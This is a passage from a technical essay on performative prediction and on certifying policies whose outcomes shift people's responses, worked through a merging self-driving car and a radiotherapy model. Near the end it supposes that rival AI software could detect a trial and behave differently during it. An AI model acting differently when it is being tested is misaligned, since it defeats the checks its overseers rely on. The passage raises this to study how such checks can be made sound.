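One suitable algorithm uses its errors on similar past cases to pick the prediction at which those errors balance. After n cases, the forecaster has n prediction rules and chooses one at random for each new person. With 1,000 tests and a million past cases, the averages for all the tests are guaranteed to be within about 0.044 of zero, with 95% probability. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, predictions that pass the right tests are performatively stable.

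Yet such predictions can be as bad as any available. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with a probability one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is right, since 50% leads to 51% and 51% leads to 50%. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more will be right on average and pass every continuous test. The mean squared error is about 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% for a fair coin toss. A forecast of 0% would be slightly too low, since the event would happen 1% of the time, but its mean squared error would be only 0.01.

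A forecast of 100% would also have an error of 0.01. If the event is a loan default, one of these forecasts leads 1% of borrowers to default and the other leads 99% to default. Squared error doesn't distinguish them. Perdomo notes that an operator can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes instead, but then accuracy is no longer the measure of success.

### A medical prediction that does harm

*When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyzes models that harm patients when doctors act on their predictions, yet still predict well afterwards.

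An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with a certain cancer. Half have fast-growing tumors, and 40% of these patients survive two years, compared with 20% if they were untreated. The other half have slow-growing tumors, and 70% of them survive two years. The hospital then adopts a model that predicts two-year survival from tumor growth. Doctors stop giving radiotherapy to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%, to spare them the side effects.

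Patients with fast-growing tumors now go untreated, and only 20% of them survive. A common way to validate such a model is to compare pairs of patients, one who survived and one who died, and count how often the survivor had the higher prediction, with ties counting as half. That figure rises from 65% to 75%, because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between patients with fast-growing tumors and the other patients. The model's original prediction of 40% is now too high, so the hospital refits it and gets 20%. Doctors still withhold treatment, so the model is stable and its predictions match the survival rates from then on, but 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die than when they were treated.

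As long as doctors follow the 50% rule, the refitted model is even performatively optimal for squared error. Its error is 0.185, compared with 0.225 for accurate predictions when everyone was treated. The error is lower because deaths are easier to predict, so a proof of optimality wouldn't protect these patients if the loss measures only prediction error.

Overall survival fell from 55% to 45% after deployment, so the hospital could have detected the problem by comparing survival before and after. But the refitted model's data contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumors, so nobody could use those data to learn what treatment would have achieved for such patients.

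### What the path reveals

The car's engineers also have older records, from the policies they deployed on the way to p = 0.5. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two consecutive refits can reveal how strongly people respond, if the response is linear and stays the same over time. For a policy with a single number, the estimate is the ratio of one change to the change before it:

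b = (p₂ − p₁)/(p₁ − p₀) = (0.392 − 0.68)/(0.68 − 0.2) = −0.6.

The engineers can then calculate the stable point without finishing the retraining:

(p₁ − bp₀)/(1 − b) = (0.68 + 0.12)/1.6 = 0.5.

Because the car's refitted policy is always 2y − 1, its engineers can also work out how the yield rate y depends on p. The slope is half of b, or −0.3, and one measured rate then gives them the whole rule, y = 0.9 − 0.3p. From this rule, they can calculate that p = 0.364 is optimal. Two refits along the path therefore provide evidence about nearby prediction and optimality that even unlimited data from the stable point can't provide. This evidence depends on the response being linear, and the engineers would have to extrapolate to use it at p = 1, since they have tried nothing above 0.68.

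The method works only while the policy is still changing. At the stable point, both changes are zero, so the ratio is undefined. The estimate becomes unreliable well before that, as the changes shrink. With 10,000 pushes per round, the standard error of b is about 0.025 for the first two refits but 0.33 for the sixth and seventh.

Applying the formula to the small random movements that remain would be misleading. Even if drivers ignored the policy completely, pooling the ratio over many rounds would give about −0.5, because a value that is high by chance is usually followed by a more ordinary one. An engineer could easily mistake this result for a strong response.

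Outside changes also distort the estimate. Suppose a new traffic law takes effect between the first and second refits and makes drivers yield to every car 5 percentage points less often. The second refit then gives p = 0.292 instead of 0.392, and the ratio is −0.81. Hardt shows that when conditions drift, the ratio reflects both the drift and people's response to the policy.

A third refit offers a partial check. If the law stays in force and nothing else changes, the next ratio is −0.6, which disagrees with −0.81. The engineers could then tell that one of their assumptions had failed, but not which one, because a nonlinear response would also make the ratios disagree.

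### Confidence regions for a stable policy

With limited data, retraining never reaches the stable point exactly, so an operator may want a margin of error. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute one. An ordinary margin of error, calculated as if the last round's data came from a fixed source, is too narrow because chance errors in earlier rounds changed the policies the operator deployed and therefore the later data.

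For the car, an error in one refit carries over to the next, multiplied by −0.6. After many rounds with 10,000 pushes each, the standard error of p is about 0.0108, but a calculation from the last round alone gives 0.0087. A 95% interval based on the smaller value would contain the stable point only 88% of the time. If the factor were −0.9, coverage would fall to about 61%.

The operator must also allow for unfinished retraining. Li and colleagues widen the region by 2B(εβ/γ)ᵗ after t rounds, where B is a limit on the size of both the starting policy and the stable one. For the car, B is 1 and the interval widens by 2 × 0.6ᵗ on each side. After four rounds this is 0.26, much larger than the sampling error. After ten rounds it is 0.012, and the whole interval extends about 0.033 either side of p = 0.5. If drivers take three months to adapt to each policy, ten rounds take two and a half years.

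Li and colleagues tested the regions on a simulated regression with two parameters. Over 1,000 trials, coverage approached 90% as the samples grew. But the simulated response was very weak (ε was about 0.02), so errors from earlier rounds hardly mattered.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to repeated gradient descent and tests it in more demanding settings, including a system that routes requests between language models and learns from the responses it chose to sample. Ordinary confidence regions covered the best model for the latest data at about the intended rate, but often missed the stable point. In a simulation with stronger feedback, further retraining didn't fix this.

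These regions describe where the stable policy is, not how good it is. After ten rounds, the car's interval excludes the best policy (p = 0.364), and with more data it would do so more firmly.

The calculation also needs data from outside the stable point. Li and colleagues estimate how errors carry over by deploying slightly altered versions of the current policy, one for each parameter. They suggest that a company could do this by charging slightly different prices in different local markets. For the car, this would mean trying values such as p = 0.45, which could also show that the car earns more by pushing less.

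## Verifying a policy against a model of the response

The merging car's first certificate covered every p from 0 to 1 but was wrong above 2/3, because the verifier applied the yield rate at p = 0.5 to every p. Records from a stable policy can't fix this, so the engineers have to assume something about the response and state that assumption in the certificate.

### What a certificate has to state

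When the kernel is fixed, a certificate names a policy, a specification and a world model. When the kernel depends on the policy, it must also state:

- the set of policies it covers, such as p from 0.4 to 0.6
- the response rule it assumes, or the set of response rules it allows
- the time allowed for adaptation, and which policy responders were used to before

For the car, the claim is then that at most 30% of pushes end in conflict for every covered p, every allowed response rule and every day in the stated period.

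Engineers could easily forget that drivers take time to adjust to a new policy. Suppose the car has been running at p = 0.68 and the operator lowers it to 0.5, where the settled conflict rate is 25%. On the first day drivers still expect the pushier car, so 30.4% of pushes end in conflict. If drivers close 1% of the gap each day, the rate takes eight days to fall below the limit. A certificate that describes only settled behavior would not cover those eight days.

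### People inside the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behavior. They doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate and easily interpretable model of it, which they say would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose giving the world model a set of possible behaviors for each person, without probabilities, and having the verifier check the specification against every one. They also let a certificate combine levels of rigor. For the car, this could mean a detailed physical model of braking and only a rough set of possibilities for the drivers.

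Someone still has to choose the set of driver responses. If it includes every possible yield rate, only a car that never pushes will pass. If it includes only the rates seen at p = 0.5, the verifier will issue the false certificate again. The set should therefore contain response rules that give a yield rate for each p, rather than yield rates that are the same for every policy.

Later work accepts the goal but reports little progress on this part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research direction, and says they remain hard to construct. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that people react differently depending on a robot's trajectory, and concludes that world models need to represent what people are thinking. *Foundation World Models for Agents that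 Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents refine a predictive model and a formal abstraction of it together, so that verification continues as they learn. This could reveal sooner that drivers' behavior has changed, but the agent would still need some basis for predicting their response to a policy it hasn't used.

### How far a sensitivity bound reaches

The simplest assumption is a limit on how strongly people respond. Suppose the distribution map is ε-sensitive, and moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L. If the operator has already deployed θ, the performative risk of a new policy θ′ is then at most

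DPR(θ, θ′) + Lε‖θ′ − θ‖.

The first term is the loss of θ′ on the records from θ, and the second allows for the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner take the lowest such bound over all past deployments. They describe a search method that uses sensitivity in this way to discard poor models without deploying them.

For the car, let the loss be 1 for a conflict and 0 for a clean merge. The outcomes −1 and +1 are two units apart, so L is 1/2. With ε = 0.6, the product Lε is 0.3, which is the slope of the yield rate. At p = 0.5 the conflict rate is 0.25, which is 0.05 below the limit. The policy can therefore change by 0.05/0.3 = 1/6, and the certificate covers p from 1/3 to 2/3.

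The upper end of the range is exactly where the true conflict rate reaches 30%. The range leaves out p = 0.25, which is actually safe, because the bound allows for yielding to either rise or fall with p. If drivers yielded with probability 0.6 + 0.3p, the records from p = 0.5 would look the same, but drivers would refuse 32.5% of pushes at p = 0.25.

The coverage depends on the margin as well as the slope, so a timid policy can support a wider certificate than an assertive one.

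| Largest slope assumed | Covered by data from p = 0.5 | Covered by data from p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0 to 0.43 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.08 to 0.32 |

With a slope limit of 1.2, the two certificates don't cover values of p between 0.32 and 0.46, so the operator knows that p = 0.2 and p = 0.5 are safe but can't certify p = 0.4.

Sampling error also reduces the margin. With the upper estimate of 25.9% from 10,000 pushes at p = 0.5, the certificate holds only up to p = 0.64.

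The main difficulty is knowing the slope limit. The average slope between deployments at p = 0.2 and p = 0.68 is 0.3, which rules out a limit of 0.2. But it doesn't establish a limit of 0.3, because the yield rate could fall steeply over part of the range and hardly at all over the rest.

The bound also weakens over many steps. Suppose the old kernel was exactly right at p = 0.5 and the car now runs at p = 2/3. Each push may then differ from the model's prediction with probability up to 0.05. By the same reasoning Dalrymple and colleagues use to allow for model error, the probability that ten pushes in a row all match the model is only guaranteed to be at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If p had risen by 0.01 instead, that lower bound would be 97%.

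### Estimating the response rule

Engineers who have tried several policies can fit a response rule to the results. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) analyzes this approach when the fitted rule may have the wrong form.

1. Deploy a range of different models and record the data that each produces.
2. Choose a family of possible distribution maps, such as all straight lines, and find the member that fits best.
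3. Calculate which model would do best if that map were correct.

The last step requires no further deployments. For the car, yield rates of 84% at p = 0.2 and 69.6% at p = 0.68 give the line 0.9 − 0.3p, which the engineers can use to calculate the conflict rate at any p.

Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

2(MisspecErr + StatErr).

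StatErr comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for many common families. MisspecErr is the error that would remain even with unlimited data because the family has the wrong form, measured as the largest error in predicted risk over all models. The factor of 2 appears because the fitted map may underestimate the chosen model's risk and overestimate the risk of the truly best model.

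Their example is a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the prediction. The forecaster doesn't know about the squared term and fits 0.5 + βθ. After trying predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forecaster gets β = μ + 0.75η. Suppose μ and η are both 0.1. The optimum under the fitted line is θ = 0.635 and the true optimum is 0.634, so the wrong model leads to almost exactly the right choice. But at θ = 1, the fitted line gives a 67.5% probability of heads, and the true probability is 70%. If a safety rule limited the probability of heads to 68%, a verifier using this line would wrongly approve θ = 1.

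A good choice of policy is therefore some evidence that the response model is safe to use in a certificate, but weaker evidence than it may seem. A verifier has to add MisspecErr and StatErr to the predicted risk before comparing the total with the limit, but cannot calculate MisspecErr without knowing the true response.

An assumption about people can sometimes limit how far the actual response departs from the model. Lin and Zrnic consider a population in which most people respond as the model predicts and the rest may respond in any way. If 5% of drivers were unpredictable, the conflict rate could be as high as 0.95(0.1 + 0.3p) + 0.05. This stays below 30% up to p = 0.54, so allowing for these drivers rules out about another eighth of the policy space.

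The alternative, searching for good policies without a response model, avoids MisspecErr but can be extremely slow. For one such method, halving the error for a policy with ten parameters takes about 2,000 times as much data, whereas halving StatErr takes four times as much. In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the model-free search improved slowly, while the plug-in method's excess risk quickly fell to a level that depended on how wrong the model was and then stayed there.

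These results are a reason to use a model, even a crude one, to decide what to try next. But the protocol needs varied deployments, and if the car's were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a third of them would break the safety limit. Lin and Zrnic also say their approach may be of limited use to someone who knows little about how the data arise.

### Testing the response rule at a third policy

When a test rejects a fixed kernel after the policy changes, the engineers learn only that they need a new kernel. A response rule predicts how the yield rate will change with the policy, so it can remain valid under a new policy, and a failed prediction is evidence against the rule.

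The line through p = 0.2 and p = 0.68 predicts a yield rate of 78.2% at p = 0.392, the next policy on the car's retraining path. The engineers can write down this prediction, deploy the policy, wait for drivers to adapt, and then compare the observed yield rate with the prediction. Yu calls for measurements that connect a world model's behavior to safety in closed-loop use, and this comparison would be one.

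The third deployment can distinguish between explanations that fit the first two equally well. If drivers had become less patient for reasons unrelated to the car, and nothing else changed, the yield rate would stay at 69.6%. About 400 pushes under each policy are usually enough to distinguish that rate from 78.2%.

It can also expose a response that isn't a straight line. Suppose drivers yield with probability

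0.9 − 0.3p − 0.5(p − 0.2)(p − 0.68).

This rule matches the line at both earlier policies but gives 81% at p = 0.392. The engineers need about 2,500 pushes under each of the three policies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because the line's prediction also contains sampling error.

Missing it matters more at p = 1, where this rule gives a conflict rate of 53% and the line gives 40%. The error there is nearly 13 points, compared with under 3 at the tested policy. Passing at p = 0.392 is good evidence for the line between 0.2 and 0.68, if the response curves gently, but much weaker evidence about p = 1.

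Testing too soon can also make the engineers reject a correct rule. When the car goes from p = 0.68 to 0.392, drivers need time to regain their patience. If the yield rate closes 1% of its remaining gap to the prediction each day, it is still only about 72% after a month and takes seven months to come within one percentage point of the prediction.

### Jumps between tested policies

Suppose the third, fourth and fifth tests all pass. Drivers might still yield to only half of all pushes when p is between 0.55 and 0.56. If nobody has tested a value in that range, the records are the same as if drivers followed the line everywhere. For any finite set of tested policies, some response rule fits every result but drops sharply between two of them, so more deployments can narrow the gaps but can't rule out a jump.

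If the slope of the conflict rate never exceeds k in magnitude and the operator has tested two policies a distance h apart, the conflict rate anywhere between them is at most the average of the two measured rates plus kh/2. With k = 0.6 and tests 0.1 apart, kh/2 is 3 percentage points. The engineers can use this bound to decide how closely to space their tests.

They could instead assume that drivers never yield more often to a pushier car. The yield rate could then still jump between policies, but the size of the jump would be limited. For example, if drivers yield 73.1% of the time at p = 0.565 and 69.6% at p = 0.68, the yield rate for every policy in between must lie between those two figures. The assumption seems reasonable for impatient drivers but would be wrong for drivers who make way for a car they expect to proceed.

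With more parameters, estimating even a linear response requires many deployments. Xue and Sun (2024) consider a response that is linear in the model's parameters in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*. Data from three deployments show the response along only two directions, so in their credit-scoring experiment with nine features, the response to the other seven remained unknown. The fitted model treated those seven features as fixed, although people in the simulation could change them.

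Almost no real data exist for checking assumptions about the shape of a response. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording each resulting distribution. Such a map would cover only the models someone had deployed, and collecting the data could be very expensive or unethical.

### A worst case over many responses

Engineers can verify a policy against every response rule close to the fitted one, rather than the fitted rule alone. Xue and Sun measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determined how quickly the sequential test could reject a wrong model. Their set contains every distribution map that, for each model θ, produces data with a divergence of at most ρ from the fitted map's data. The *distributionally robust performative risk* of θ is its highest expected loss over this set. If the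 set contains the true map, the true performative risk of θ can't exceed this value.

We can apply this to the car by treating 0.9 − 0.3p as the fitted rule and finding the highest conflict rate within each radius.

| Radius, ρ | Worst conflict rate at p = 0.5 | Largest p that stays within the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 27.0% | 0.60 |
| 0.005 | 29.4% | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 34.0% | 0.38 |

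The worst case may be a different rule at each p, so the set includes rules that jump, as long as they stay close to the line. But someone has to choose the radius. If drivers actually refuse 30% of pushes at p = 0.5, a radius of 0.005 is too small to include that response, and the guarantee does not apply.

Xue and Sun suggest listing the distribution maps one wants protection against and choosing the smallest radius that includes them all at the resulting policy. One can also collect a small calibration sample from the people of interest and choose the radius that performs best on it. Both methods need information from outside the original records, as did the earlier bound over every permitted intervention.

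The set excludes any response to which the fitted map gives zero probability, however large the radius, because the divergence is then infinite. If the engineers' model has only "yield" and "hold", no radius covers a driver who speeds up to block the car. This seems a serious weakness when the responders are inventive. The allowance for 5% of drivers being unpredictable does cover new behavior, as long as the loss counts the resulting harm.

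*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) uses sets that depend on the decision. Engineers could use such sets to allow a wider range of responses for policies far from any they have tested, much as the sensitivity bound does.

When the fitted map is right, the robust optimum can do worse than the ordinary one and, by definition, can't do better. In Xue and Sun's credit simulations, the robust model did better in the worst case, though not for every response, when the true response could differ moderately or greatly from the assumed one.

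Retraining against the worst case can greatly reduce overall accuracy. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) simulated two groups that no single linear classifier could serve well, with 80% of people in one and 20% in the other. At the weakest response they tested, ordinary retraining settled at an accuracy of 89.3% for the majority and 54.0% for the minority. Retraining against the worst case settled at 68.7% and 67.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 83.4% to 68.4%. An operator might accept this to protect the minority, but it is a large loss for anyone who cares only about the average. They designed the two groups to force a trade-off, so these figures don't predict how much accuracy would be lost elsewhere.

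### Responders that nobody can model

All these methods seem most doubtful when the responders are capable AI systems. A rival company's software could follow the line at every tested value of p and depart from it at the next value. It could also detect a trial and behave differently during it, or an update could change its behavior overnight.

Large groups of people are easier to model in one respect, because differences between individuals smooth out the overall response. Suppose each human driver yields only to cars that push less often than some personal threshold. If the thresholds vary widely, the overall yield rate falls gradually as p rises, even though each driver switches abruptly. But a thousand cars running the same software may all have the same threshold and switch together. A slope limit that is reasonable for a city full of human drivers could therefore be badly wrong for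 one rival fleet.

Such software may also respond to more details of a policy than human drivers do. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that people usually react to a model's predictions, or to simple statistics of its behavior, rather than to its exact parameters. For human drivers, then, the engineers can plausibly measure the size of a policy change by the change in p. A rival's software might respond to the timing of a push or the angle of approach, so two policies with the same p could still differ greatly in the features it responds to.

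Dalrymple and colleagues answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a verifier can allow for uncertainty in the model, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The point about explicit assumptions is persuasive, but the argument from dangerous AI is less so, because an AI system might have an accurate model of other agents that its developers can neither extract nor check.

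It is more practical to restrict the policies and how fast they may change, so that verification depends less on the response model. To certify p from 0.45 to 0.55, the engineers need only a limit on the response within that range, and the measured margin at p = 0.5 allows a slope of up to 1. Certifying p = 1 would require knowing the response over a range where they have no data.

The limit on how fast the policy changes must depend on how quickly the other agents adapt. Suppose the operator raises p by 0.01 a week from 0.5 and plans to stop when conflicts reach 30%. If drivers close 1% of the gap between their current and settled behavior each day, conflicts reach 30% when p is about 0.79. With p held there, conflicts would keep rising to almost 34%. If the operator raised p by 0.01 a month instead, conflicts would reach 30% when p is about 0.70 and settle at 31%. Because conflicts still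 pass 30% at the slower pace, the operator should stop raising p before they reach it.

Small steps don't protect against jumps in the response. If a rival fleet's software switches at p = 0.51, a step from 0.50 to 0.52 triggers the same response as a step to 0.60. The harm then depends on how quickly the operator notices and whether going back restores the old response. If the yield rate fell from 74% to 50% at once, the sequential test would typically reject the response rule after about 22 pushes, provided the engineers had chosen a suitable rival kernel. The test would not give this early warning if the response built up over months.

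Restricting policies has a drawback too. At 0.01 a month, going from p = 0.5 to 0.6 takes ten months, and an operator under commercial pressure may not wait. Still, when nobody can model the responders well, restricting policies seems a better basis for a certificate than extending a response curve far beyond the data, because it relies on a weaker assumption and the operator can check more of it. The certificate should also lapse when the rival updates its software, even if the car's own policy hasn't changed, unless the allowed set of responses already covers the new version.
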